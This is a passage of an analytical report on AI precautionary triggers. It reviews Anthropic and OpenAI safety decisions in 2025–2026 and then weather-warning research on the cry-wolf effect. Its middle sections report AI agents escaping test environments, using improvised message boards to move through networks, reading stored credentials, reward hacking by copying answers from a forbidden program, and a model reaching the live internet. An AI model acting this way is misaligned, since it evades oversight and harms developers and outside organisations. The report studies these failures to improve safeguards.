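| 3.1 | April 2 | Anthropic defined its threshold for AI research more clearly, as a doubling of the rate of progress in AI capabilities and not of researchers' productivity. It also stated that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate. |
| 3.2 | April 29 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, gained the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. |
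| 3.3 | May 26 | Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, and its rules for reporting on individual models between the regular reports. |

Critics regard version 3.0 as a retreat, and the sentence about pausing in version 3.1 illustrates their concern. A trigger is useful because it commits a developer to stopping before it knows what it would lose by stopping. The freedom to pause, which every company already has, involves no such commitment. Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* quotes a related complaint from the computer scientist Cal Newport, that Anthropic and OpenAI describe the terrible things their products may do and then go back to building them. That complaint could apply to a company that regularly reports unclosed gaps while continuing development.

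Anthropic defends itself by arguing that a promise it cannot keep protects nobody, and that publishing the gaps may help produce rules that bind everyone. It says its commitment to safety has not changed. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic argued that its safeguards prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might force a company to pause. That argument is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's admission that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps) had escaped from a test environment and hacked three organisations.

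The defence of the rewrite itself is stronger, because even an early trigger prevents no loss if it calls for a response that one company cannot carry out alone. But this explains only why Anthropic dropped requirements that it could not meet, not why a company should avoid binding itself to pause. A company can pause without anyone's help, although this may do little good if competitors carry on. Version 3.0 also makes the policy harder to judge. Outsiders could have checked whether Anthropic trained a model without a required safeguard, but it is much harder to tell whether Anthropic has responded adequately to a gap that it described itself.

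### The forced withdrawal of two models

The United States government acted on inconclusive evidence in June 2026, without a published threshold. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the ban included citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it shut down the models for everyone.

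Transformer's account, which rests partly on unconfirmed reports, traces the decision to researchers at Amazon. Government staff had tested Fable before its release and not told Anthropic to hold it back. Soon afterwards, the Amazon researchers got the model to disclose flaws in some software. They told Anthropic, and an independent security expert thought the finding unimportant. Amazon's chief executive then mentioned it on a call with officials, who took it far more seriously. They reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models and told it little about their concerns. When Anthropic objected, the government imposed the controls.

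Anthropic says officials gave it "verbal evidence of a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", meaning a way around the model's safeguards that works only for some requests, and it calls the order a misunderstanding. Anthropic has a stake in this account because it lost its product, but a week later Transformer could not establish how serious the weakness was either, or whether it was a jailbreak at all. Transformer also could not tell whether officials were acting on security grounds, out of dislike for Anthropic, or both. According to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, the wider concern was that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might misuse advanced models.

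In late June, the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to some trusted American organisations. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic planned to begin restoring general access on July 1, so most users went without the models for almost three weeks. Security experts led by Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, argued that the shutdown hurt people defending computer systems more than it hurt attackers. If they were right, the response increased some of the risk it was meant to reduce.

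The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the US lifted the controls after Anthropic added more safeguards. This is equally consistent with the company repairing a real weakness and with officials ending a false alarm once they had a concession to point to. The evidence leans towards a false alarm, because the only outside expert on record was unimpressed by the finding, but the government may know things it has not disclosed.

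A written trigger might at least have shown what the two sides disagreed about. In the week after the order, Anthropic and the White House were reportedly working on common measures of how serious a jailbreak is. These would cover how far it gets past the safeguards, what abilities it exposes and what harm could follow in practice. Officials had needed those measures before June 12, when they had to decide how much one finding mattered.

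### Warning signs before the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI staff had a stronger warning sign than the weak one officials in Washington were reacting strongly to at the time, but they responded weakly. The models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, during tests of their hacking skills, also got into parts of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* attributes the break-in mainly to a research model that only OpenAI staff could use, and notes that the models were running with reduced safeguards.

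Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes two signs that came before the breach. In late May, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission and one using an improvised message board. On June 27, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using such a board to move through the network. The staff on duty decided the test did not need to stop. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

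The agents then ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) put the cost to OpenAI in the millions.

This warning was missed even though the monitoring tool worked. It alerted people who could act, and they chose not to. Their decision looks worse in hindsight, and judging it fairly would require knowing how many similar alerts had been false alarms. Still, stopping one test for a day or two does little harm, so under the cost-loss rule even a modest chance of a break-in would have justified stopping it.

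In June, the test continued because nobody had shown that it was dangerous. OpenAI has since changed that default. If its monitoring finds a likely breach of an important security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The break-in also exposed a gap in what the thresholds covered. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against a model's risks during development only at the Critical level, and GPT-5.6 Sol, another of the models involved, had reached only High, the level below. OpenAI's later tests suggest that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident, but those safeguards were not in use during the test. European law has a similar gap for harm that a model causes before release. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging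 Face breach*, developers must report serious incidents only once a model is on the market, and the research model never was.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI acted much faster on its next inconclusive result. In early August 2026, a few days of tests and expert assessments showed large advances in Astra, a model that OpenAI had not yet released. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

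Without waiting for proof, OpenAI extended its monitoring, paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet its stricter security rules, and arranged for government agencies and safety organisations to test the model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this may be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

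By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Astra had achieved a perfect score on a public test of exploiting known flaws, but those flaws might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, and Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts then set Astra to work on a well-protected browser and operating system, where it found unknown flaws and turned them into working attacks. The extra monitoring that began in August was therefore a response to a real danger.

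OpenAI settled a question about hacking in 25 days, while Anthropic had not settled a similar question about biology after nine months. The most likely reason is that hacking is easier to test. Experts can give a model real software on an isolated computer and see whether its attack works, so the test is almost the same as the dangerous task. Nobody can safely test a biological weapon this way, so researchers have to use quizzes or harmless laboratory tasks and then argue about how well these represent the dangerous task. A precaution against hacking may therefore need to last only a few weeks, while one against biological misuse can continue indefinitely unless someone sets a condition for ending it.

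The confirmation still depends on OpenAI's judgment. The definition refers to "many" protected systems, but the examples OpenAI published from its expert assessments cover one browser and one operating system. OpenAI also had a reason to decide the question before a release it was preparing. But the Critical rating is easier to believe because it obliged the company to adopt stronger safeguards, against its commercial interest.

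### OpenAI's pauses

Astra was only part of the reason OpenAI slowed down that summer. On July 20, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described an earlier, smaller pause. Staff using a model designed for long tasks had seen new kinds of failure that OpenAI's pre-release tests had not caught. The company suspended access to the model and used the failures to design new tests.

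After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. This stage of training rewards a model for successful behaviour. OpenAI used the two weeks to strengthen its research systems and extend its monitoring, which had missed some of the work in which models could use tools. It held back its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on August 28, once new safety and security requirements were in place.

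OpenAI's investigation had found a cause in the training. Some models had received rewards after exploiting weaknesses in their environment, including one that copied the answer to its task from a program it was not supposed to read. According to Axios, OpenAI believes such rewards can reinforce the behaviour, so repairing the network alone would not have been enough.

To see whether its corrections had worked, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks designed to tempt them into attacking the surrounding security systems instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, and OpenAI calls Astra its most aligned model so far, but a model can easily recognise a test based on one well-known incident.

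Another model escaped on September 20, just over three weeks after the large run restarted. It was supposed to answer research questions using a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. Detection had improved since June, but the response was still unreliable. The automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

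OpenAI then extended the pause to all training and testing of its most capable models, along with any other use that gave them tools. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's reason. Its safety case, a structured argument that a project is safe enough to continue, had assumed that the model "could not access the live internet", but the model had now done so. Because a written assumption had proved false, staff did not have to decide whether an ambiguous score was high enough.

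That also gave OpenAI a fairly precise condition for resuming. It had to confirm that it had closed the gap and then run more simulated attacks on the system. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes a looser statement from OpenAI, which promised to resume only when it was "confident" in additional safeguards. The pause ended on October 1, and OpenAI planned to start a new run rather than continue training the model that had escaped.

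The company has not disclosed the total cost of these pauses, and it expects to need more. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any large reinforcement learning run. If those documents list their assumptions, each assumption could serve as a trigger of the kind that worked in September.

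### How the cases turned out

A case counts as confirmed here if later evidence showed the danger was present, unfounded if evidence showed it was absent, and unresolved otherwise.

| Decision | Later evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic activates ASL-3 safeguards, May 2025 | Quick tests and a laboratory trial remain ambiguous | Unresolved |
| OpenAI rates ChatGPT Agent High for biology, July 2025 | None that settles whether it could help a novice | Unresolved |
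| Anthropic finds that Claude Opus 4.6 has not crossed its AI research threshold, February 2026 | Anthropic itself finds the question increasingly hard to answer | Unresolved |
| The US government forces two models offline, June 2026 | It lifts the controls after Anthropic adds safeguards | Unresolved, perhaps unfounded |
| OpenAI lets a test continue after an alert, June 2026 | Models break into Hugging Face in July | Confirmed, a missed warning |
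| OpenAI restricts work on Astra, August 2026 | Stronger tests show Critical hacking ability | Confirmed |
| OpenAI pauses training after the break-in, announced in August 2026 | The break-in had already happened, and it finds a cause in its training | Confirmed |
| OpenAI pauses training again, September 2026 | The gap in its network restrictions was real | Confirmed, with little harm |

None of the cases is clearly unfounded, but this is poor evidence that false alarms are rare. A developer can confirm a danger with one convincing demonstration, but to show that an alarm was unfounded, it has to rule the danger out, which the original tests could not do. False alarms will therefore tend to stay unresolved for years. Cases where precautions worked can also stay unresolved, because if ASL-3 safeguards stopped someone from making a weapon, the result would look the same as if nobody had tried.

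Four of the alarms went off while the evidence was still inconclusive: the two biology precautions, the forced withdrawal and the restrictions on Astra. Only the last is known to have been correct, so the share of false alarms among the four could be anywhere from 0 to 75 percent, depending on the other three. One correct alarm is also weak evidence about alarms in general. Even if 95 percent of such alarms were false, the first one to be settled would still have a 1 in 20 chance of being correct.

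The cases are also not independent, because all the confirmed ones come from one company within about four months and concern hacking or models escaping their restrictions. A company with weaker monitoring, or less willingness to publish its failures, would have a cleaner record without being any safer. The list also leaves out models that developers tested and cleared without public doubt, which is where any undetected misses would be.

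Even a few cases can refute a sweeping claim. Astra shows that a developer can be right to act before it has proof, and the Hugging Face break-in shows that a working detector is not enough if staff are allowed to dismiss its alerts. Neither case could support a numerical threshold.

The record is even weaker evidence about how hard alignment is. OpenAI attributes the break-in to models trying to complete the tests they had been given, not to any plan of their own, and its corrective training seems to have worked on Astra. This is consistent with alignment being easy, but also with alignment being hard and developers having corrected only the visible faults so far. Another model escaped in September, so the corrections made by then had not solved the problem everywhere.

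## Whether false alarms stop people responding

Three of the four alarms that AI developers and the US government acted on before the evidence was conclusive may still turn out to be false. A false alarm wastes the response and may also make people less willing to respond next time. If this cry-wolf effect is large, a developer has a reason to set its threshold above the one given by the cost-loss rule. Most of the evidence comes from weather warnings. The effect appears in experiments but is usually small, and field studies have produced conflicting results.

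The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz tested the idea in laboratory experiments, which he described in *Cry Wolf* (1984). Volunteers expected an electric shock, learned that it would not come, and then faced the same threat again. The second threat frightened them less, but fear is only one reason to act, so this does not show that people would protect themselves less. Breznitz also suggested that people who respond to a false alarm can feel they have lost face, according to *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing by Brenda Mackie for University College London's Warning Research Centre.

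People may also stop responding for a sensible reason. *Behavioral Fatigue* (Harvey, 2020) points out that each evacuation order not followed by a disaster is evidence that such orders signal less danger than people had thought. After enough of these orders, staying at home may look like the better choice. Someone who reasons this way is applying the cost-loss rule with a lower probability of disaster, and should respond again given good evidence that the next alarm is more reliable.

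### Tornado warnings

About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, but the ratio varies from place to place, so researchers can compare areas where it is high and low. Simmons and Sutter (2009) did this in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, using deaths and injuries from 1986 to 2004. Where the false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, a tornado's expected deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher and its expected injuries 14 to 32 percent higher, other things being equal. The effect appeared whichever area and period they used to calculate the ratio.

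This is the strongest evidence that false alarms lead to deaths, but it does not imply that forecasters should have raised their threshold for issuing warnings. Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and the length of notice had effects of about the same size on casualties. They concluded that the National Weather Service could not save lives by detecting more tornadoes if that meant more false alarms, or by reducing false alarms if that meant detecting fewer tornadoes.

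Forecasters have since raised the threshold for issuing tornado warnings. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that forecasters now miss more tornadoes and give residents less time to take cover. Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms still had merit, because tornadoes are more likely to kill people in areas that have had many false alarms.

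Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed 804 people by telephone about what they did when they heard a warning, which casualty records don't show. The interviews followed 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010, usually within a month. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have protected themselves. The team estimated that a ratio ten percentage points higher was associated with about 18 percent lower odds of taking any action, and about 39 percent lower odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing.

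Trainor and colleagues urge caution about this result, and the study's design justifies it. The response rate was only 11 percent. For each event, they interviewed people in only one county, so the ratio could take at most 17 values, and any other difference between those counties could have produced the pattern. The events ranged from false alarms to tornadoes in the second-highest category of strength, but the analysis did not adjust for storm strength.

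The people Trainor and colleagues interviewed also had little idea how common false alarms were. Nearly two-thirds rated the frequency in their area as 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale where 1 meant "never", although the actual false alarm ratio in most areas was above 50 percent. After adjusting for other factors, the researchers found that the actual ratio did not predict the perceived ratio, and that the perceived ratio did not predict whether people acted.

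*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no sign that false alarms reduce protective action. The researchers surveyed 4,162 adults online in 12 southeastern states in the summer of 2016. On average, participants thought 39 percent of tornado warnings in their area were false, but the actual figure for their counties was about 87 percent. Participants' estimates were not correlated with their counties' actual figures, and the actual figures did not predict whether people reported acting on a past warning.

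Participants who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to report acting on warnings, perhaps because people who follow warnings closely also notice more of the false ones. About 58 percent said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen next time, while 38 percent said they would second-guess future warnings. Their main feelings after a false alarm were relief and gratitude. Lim and colleagues advise forecasters to issue a tornado warning when in doubt.

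### Why the tornado studies disagree

Too little variation in the false alarm ratio does not explain why the southeastern surveys conflict with the telephone interviews. About 30 percent of survey participants lived in counties where every tornado warning in the previous five years had been false, which could have hidden a real effect. But based on the surveys' 95 percent confidence intervals, a ratio ten points higher would lower the odds of acting by at most about 3 percent in one pair of surveys and 6 percent in the other, far below the 18 percent from the telephone interviews.

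Memory may explain some of the difference between the two studies' results. Trainor and colleagues asked about a recent event, whereas Lim and colleagues relied on people's memories of a past tornado, and people may remember themselves as more careful than they were. If nearly everyone does this, the answers might not show a real difference between counties.

Casualty figures do not depend on memory, but they are affected by more than how people respond to warnings. Most American tornado deaths occur in the Southeast, partly because so many people there live in mobile homes. The region's false-alarm ratio, as calculated by Lim and colleagues, is also higher than the national one. If an analysis does not fully adjust for housing, deaths caused by flimsy homes could therefore appear to be caused by false alarms. Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal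 forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, make a similar objection to observational studies in general. Forecast accuracy varies with where people live, but so do wealth, danger and attitudes to risk.

It is also puzzling that the actual ratio could influence people who do not know it. They might react to experience without being able to put a number on it, for example by hesitating because the last two sirens were false alarms. Or the ratio might have no influence, and people in those places might shelter less for some other reason. Experiments can separate these explanations more easily than surveys can, because researchers decide who receives the false alarms.

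### Salting roads and buying protection

In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had students play the manager of a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice. On each of 60 nights, the student could pay $1,000 to salt the roads or risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell below freezing, a cost-loss ratio of 20 percent. Most students received advice from a computer program, and the researchers varied the probability of freezing at which it recommended salt. The results below are for the 354 students in the analysis and come from LeClerc's 2014 dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, which describes the experiment in full.

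| Threshold for advising salt | Nights with that advice | False alarms | Freezes missed, out of 18 | Trust in the forecast (1 to 6) | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

The compliance figure compares students' choices with those of a control group that received no advice. A value of 1.00 means the advice made no difference.

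Students complied less when the threshold was 10 percent than when it was 20 percent. LeClerc and Joslyn regard this as the first controlled evidence of a cry-wolf effect in decisions about weather, but Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports that they considered the effect only moderate. The two groups' false-alarm ratios differed by just four percentage points. A larger difference was that the more sensitive program recommended salt on 56 of 60 nights, so its advice barely helped students tell which nights were dangerous. Some students may have ignored the advice for that reason, not because they had lost faith in it.

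Raising the threshold beyond 20 percent did not help. At 30 percent, compliance was almost the same, and the program missed four more freezes. At 40 percent, the advice had no influence, although trust was slightly higher than in any other group. A company that followed the cost-loss rule would have chosen 20 percent and would have gained nothing by raising it to protect its credibility.

Some students also saw the probability of freezing. Their trust was 0.25 points higher on average, compared with a gain of 0.30 from raising the threshold from 10 to 20 percent, which removed nine false alarms. Their decisions also reduced expected costs by about $50 a night, compared with $37 from raising the threshold. Showing the probability therefore improved decisions at least as much as removing the false alarms did. However, trust remained low in every group, and the students had only a small cash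 prize at stake.

Hembach-Stunden and colleagues compared false alarms with missed warnings. They gave 2,000 people in the United Kingdom 500 points, worth £5, in each of ten imaginary seasons. Extreme weather would destroy all the points unless the participant had bought protection. Participants saw a forecast that included a probability, then stated the most they would pay for protection. For the first nine seasons, one group received accurate forecasts, another received too many warnings and a third received too few. In the tenth season, all three groups received accurate forecasts, though participants did not know this.

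| Forecasts in the first nine seasons | Seasons with a false alarm | Seasons with a miss | Offer in season ten after a warning | Offer in season ten without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 13% | 13% | 330 | 170 |
| Too many warnings | 48% | 14% | 305 | 170 |
| Too few warnings | 13% | 47% | 349 | 202 |

In an experiment by Hembach-Stunden and colleagues, frequent false alarms reduced what people would pay after a warning by 25 points, or about 8 percent. In that group, 58 percent of warnings had been false, compared with 25 percent in the accurate group. A participant who judged warnings only by that record and wanted only to maximise average winnings would have offered about 211 points instead of 373, a fall of more than 40 percent. The actual fall was far smaller, probably in part because people could also see the stated probability, which affected offers much more than the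 history of errors did. People who had seen many false alarms still paid more when the stated probability was higher.

Members of the group with too few warnings offered more after a warning than anyone else, even though about four in five of their warnings had been false, a higher share than in the group with too many. They had each seen only one or two warnings, on average, and many disasters that came without a warning. They apparently concluded that the forecasts understated the danger. The false-alarm ratio is therefore a poor guide to how people will respond when alarms are rare and misses are common.

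False alarms also had a more lasting effect than misses. False alarms in the first three seasons reduced offers in the tenth about as much as those in the last three did. Recent misses mattered more than early ones when there was no warning. If AI alarms work the same way, an early false alarm could still weaken the response to a correct one much later. But this was a 14-minute online study with ten rounds, and the result may not hold for policy made over years.

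### Missed warnings and explanations

Misses damage trust too, so an agency that raises its threshold to protect its reputation risks damaging it through more misses. In the experiment with imaginary seasons, people trusted the forecasts less after either too few warnings or too many. Lim and colleagues cite a survey by Ripberger and colleagues in which people who perceived more misses trusted the National Weather Service less and were less willing to respond to future tornado warnings. The road-salting program lost its influence once it missed 11 of 18 freezes.

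The two errors can still have opposite effects on behaviour. People spent less on protection after false alarms but more after misses, even though misses made them trust the forecasts less. After a warning, people who had experienced many misses paid less attention to the stated probability, so they were likely to overspend when the danger was low. The comparison applies less well to catastrophic risks, because people can become more careful after a miss only if they survive it.

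Fear of the cry-wolf effect can cause missed warnings. Mackie (2016) warns in *Deaf Ears* that emergency agencies may play down a threat or delay a warning because they worry that the public will tire of the message. Harvey describes a related case from March 2020, when British officials argued against an early lockdown partly because people might soon stop complying. In an open letter, 681 behavioural scientists, including Harvey, asked the government for its evidence of this "behavioural fatigue", and it produced none. The epidemiologist Neil Ferguson later estimated that a lockdown one week earlier would have saved 20,000 lives. Fatigue with long restrictions differs from distrust after false alarms, but in both cases officials can give up a real benefit to avoid a public reaction that might not happen.

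Explaining a false alarm seems to be a better way to limit the damage. According to Mackie's briefing, people who understand why an alarm was false usually respond as readily to the next one. The briefing gives no figures, but LeClerc cites research on car warning systems that also found people tolerate false alarms better when they can recognise the cause. Yet Trainor and colleagues note that nobody routinely tells the public that a tornado warning was false, or why.

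When no one explains a false alarm, people come up with their own explanations. Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, and 41 percent described a reasonable warning of something that then did not happen. Another 35 percent described a warning without good cause, and a few of them mentioned lies. People could describe the same tornado warning either way, depending on whether anyone had explained what forecasters saw on the radar.

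Explaining the general rule in advance may achieve much less. In an earlier road-salting experiment, LeClerc told students how the program produced its advice and why following it would benefit them in the long run, but this made no difference. Most of the program's recommendations to salt were false alarms, and students followed its advice for an average of three nights before giving up on it. A developer cannot rely on a careful published policy alone to protect its credibility after a false alarm. It will probably also have to explain what it saw and what it later learned.

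### How far the evidence applies to AI

A household has minutes to decide whether to shelter from a tornado, but the executives, safety staff and officials who respond to most AI alarms usually have time to question the evidence. They can also commit to a response beforehand, as OpenAI has with its 30-minute rule for security alerts, which makes it harder for someone tired of false alarms to ignore one. But the staff who let a test continue in June 2026 were also professionals, and a minister who has publicly defended a false alarm may be more embarrassed than a householder. None of these experiments or tornado studies tested organisations, so it is unknown whether firms and governments are more or less prone to the cry-wolf effect than households.

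The effect of having so few AI alarms is also unknown. The counties in the southeastern surveys averaged about 13 tornado warnings in five years, and some students received 56 recommendations to salt in one sitting. The four inconclusive AI alarms are too few for anyone to learn reliably how often such alarms are false, and the group given too few weather warnings did not hold one or two false ones against the forecasts. But each AI alarm attracts far more attention than a siren in one county, so a single error could do more harm.

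The cry-wolf effect probably applies with little change to automatic alerts inside a company. Monitoring systems can produce many of them, and these alerts resemble the machine alarms in several experiments that LeClerc reviews, in which people responded more slowly when alarms were often false.

Slow feedback probably makes the effect stronger. People usually know within an hour whether a tornado has come, but it may take years to learn whether an AI alarm was correct, and if nothing happens in the meantime, many people will take that as proof that it was false. A source that has lost people's trust must also wait longer for a confirmed alarm to restore it. And a miss that nobody discovers can't make people more cautious the way misses did in the experiment.

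Slow feedback also makes it harder to use probabilities, which helped a great deal in the road-salting experiment. Those probabilities came from a forecasting system with a long record, and students saw how each night turned out. A developer that announces a 5 percent chance of danger has no such record. Giving a probability may still be more honest than giving a warning without one, but there is little reason to expect it to raise trust as much as it did in the experiment.

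The commercial interests of AI developers are the clearest reason to expect false alarms to discourage response more for AI than for tornadoes. The National Weather Service earns nothing from a tornado warning. A developer that calls its model dangerous is also telling customers how capable the model is, and may be supporting rules that would burden its rivals. If the alarm proves false, listeners can suspect marketing as well as an honest mistake. Some Americans suspect even public forecasters of lying, and Trainor and colleagues found that people who trusted their local weather providers less thought false alarms were more common.

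An alarm that costs the developer money, like OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra, is harder to dismiss in this way. The same suspicion should apply to a developer's silence, because a company has a reason not to raise an alarm about a model it wants to sell. None of the experiments varied the motives of whoever issued the warning, so we can only guess at the size of this effect, though its direction is fairly clear.

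## Adjusting the threshold when alarms use up trust

The cost-loss rule assumes that somebody acts on every alarm. If false alarms make executives or officials less willing to act, the worked example needs another quantity: r, the chance that they heed an alarm. The simplest assumption is that r falls steadily as the false-alarm ratio rises:

r = 1 − k × (false-alarm ratio)

The constant k measures how strongly people react to errors. If k is 0, they heed every alarm, and if k is 1, the share of alarms they heed equals the share that prove correct, so when 86 percent are false they heed 14 percent. There is little evidence on k. The experiment in which people paid for protection against extreme weather implies a value of about 0.2, and the telephone interviews about tornadoes imply about 0.5 for someone with an even chance of acting.

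An alarm that everyone ignores saves nothing and costs nothing, so the developer should choose the threshold that maximises:

r × [p × hit rate × (eL − C) − (1 − p) × false-alarm rate × C]

The hit rate is the share of hard worlds in which the trigger fires. The expression in square brackets is the average saving if people heeded every alarm. With the example's numbers (p = 10 percent, C = 1, L = 100, e = 0.5), this saving equals 4.9 times the hit rate minus 0.9 times the false-alarm rate.

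At the original threshold of −0.38, the bracket is 4.17. If k is 0.5, r, the share of alarms people heed, is 57 percent, which reduces the saving to 2.38. Raising the threshold to 0.1 misses more hard worlds, so the bracket falls by 2 percent, but r rises by 3 percent and the saving rises slightly to 2.42. Raising the threshold further to 1.3 would cut the bracket by another third and raise r only to 70 percent. The saving would therefore fall, so the developer should stop at about 0.1.

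If k is 1, it should go all the way to 1.3. The bracket still falls by a third, but r nearly triples, from 14 to 40 percent.

| k | Best threshold | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Alarms heeded | Expected cost | Expected cost at −0.38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.38 | 65% | 3% | 100% | 5.83 | 5.83 |
| 0.2 | −0.25 | 60% | 4% | 83% | 6.54 | 6.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 46% | 8% | 59% | 7.58 | 7.62 |
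| 0.8 | 0.8 | 21% | 24% | 43% | 8.49 | 8.69 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 10% | 42% | 40% | 8.90 | 9.41 |

At the values of k that the evidence suggests, lost trust greatly reduces the trigger's benefit, and moving the threshold recovers almost none of the loss. With k at 0.5, the trigger loses about two-fifths of its benefit, and the best adjustment, which raises the threshold, recovers only 0.04. Even at that higher threshold, 82 percent of alarms are false. This conclusion changes completely only if people trust alarms strictly in proportion to their accuracy.

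A better test helps much more when alarms use up trust. Doubling the gap between the average scores in the two worlds from 1.5 to 3 saves 0.48 if people heed every alarm. If k is 1, it saves 2.2, because the wider gap lets the developer avoid most false alarms without missing many hard worlds.

The developer could also keep the precaution in place all the time instead of waiting for an alarm. In this example, always responding gives a loss of 6.0, which is lower than any trigger achieves once k is above about 0.05. That comparison assumes that staff follow a standing precaution routinely but act on each alarm only if they find it convincing.

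### What weather and flood models add

Forecasters have worked on this problem for decades. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith (2004) start by assigning dollar costs to the fable. Responding to an alarm costs six villagers an hour's work each, at $10 an hour, or $60 in total. A wolf that takes three sheep worth $200 each costs them $600. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10 percent, and the villagers should tolerate many false alarms, though in the story they stop responding after two or three.

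Roulston and Smith then let compliance depend on the warning threshold, w. In their simplest version the two are equal, so a forecaster who warns at a probability of 30 percent gets 30 percent compliance. They also assume that forecasts are reliable and that every probability from 0 to 1 is equally common. If responding costs almost nothing, the benefit of the warnings is proportional to w × (1 − w²), where w is compliance and 1 − w² is the share of dangerous events that the warnings cover. This is largest when w is 1/√3, or about 58 percent, although the ordinary cost-loss rule would put the threshold near zero. The UK Met Office used a threshold of 60 percent for its early warnings of severe weather, and Roulston and Smith suggest that imperfect compliance might justify it.

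They find a less extreme threshold when people are more tolerant of false alarms. With a cost-loss ratio of 1 percent and mild intolerance of false alarms, the best threshold is about 30 percent, and using it more than halves the expected cost. By their formula, compliance roughly doubles, from 40 to 79 percent.

But that large gain depends on having many confident forecasts. When high probabilities are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms, Roulston and Smith find that raising the threshold reduces the expected cost by less than 5 percent, because hardly any warning is certain enough to make people act. The AI example is similar. Even with k at 1, moving the threshold from −0.38 to 1.3 reduces the expected cost by only about 5 percent.

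Real trust rises and falls with events, but in their model it does not depend on the past. Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2022), in *Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness*, simulated 1,000 years of floods in a community whose trust in warnings runs from 0 to 1. In the basic version, a correct warning adds 0.1, and a false alarm or a miss subtracts 0.1. Preparedness is the average of trust and the community's memory of past floods, which halves every 25 years. When a warning comes before a flood, a fully prepared community avoids 80 percent of the damage and a half-prepared one about 55 percent.

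In a simulation by Sawada and colleagues, a run of false alarms left the community so badly prepared that the next severe flood did extra damage despite a correct warning. They call this harm to preparedness the "implicit cost" of a false alarm. Because of it, the best warning threshold was fairly high even when responding cost nothing.

Trust mattered most in communities with high levees. Floods there are too rare to keep memories fresh, and forecasters get few chances to earn trust with a correct warning. AI catastrophes are an extreme case, since nobody remembers one and no warner has correctly predicted one. Memory and trust may have to come from smaller incidents instead, such as OpenAI's correct alarm about Astra's hacking ability.

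The simulated losses were nearly the same for any threshold near the best one. Sawada and colleagues think this may be why field studies of the cry-wolf effect disagree, because agencies that already warn at about the right level would show only weak signs of it. This also means a developer that roughly knows k need not worry much about small errors in its threshold. Neither team fitted its model to data on how people respond, so the 58 percent and the steps of 0.1 are only illustrations.

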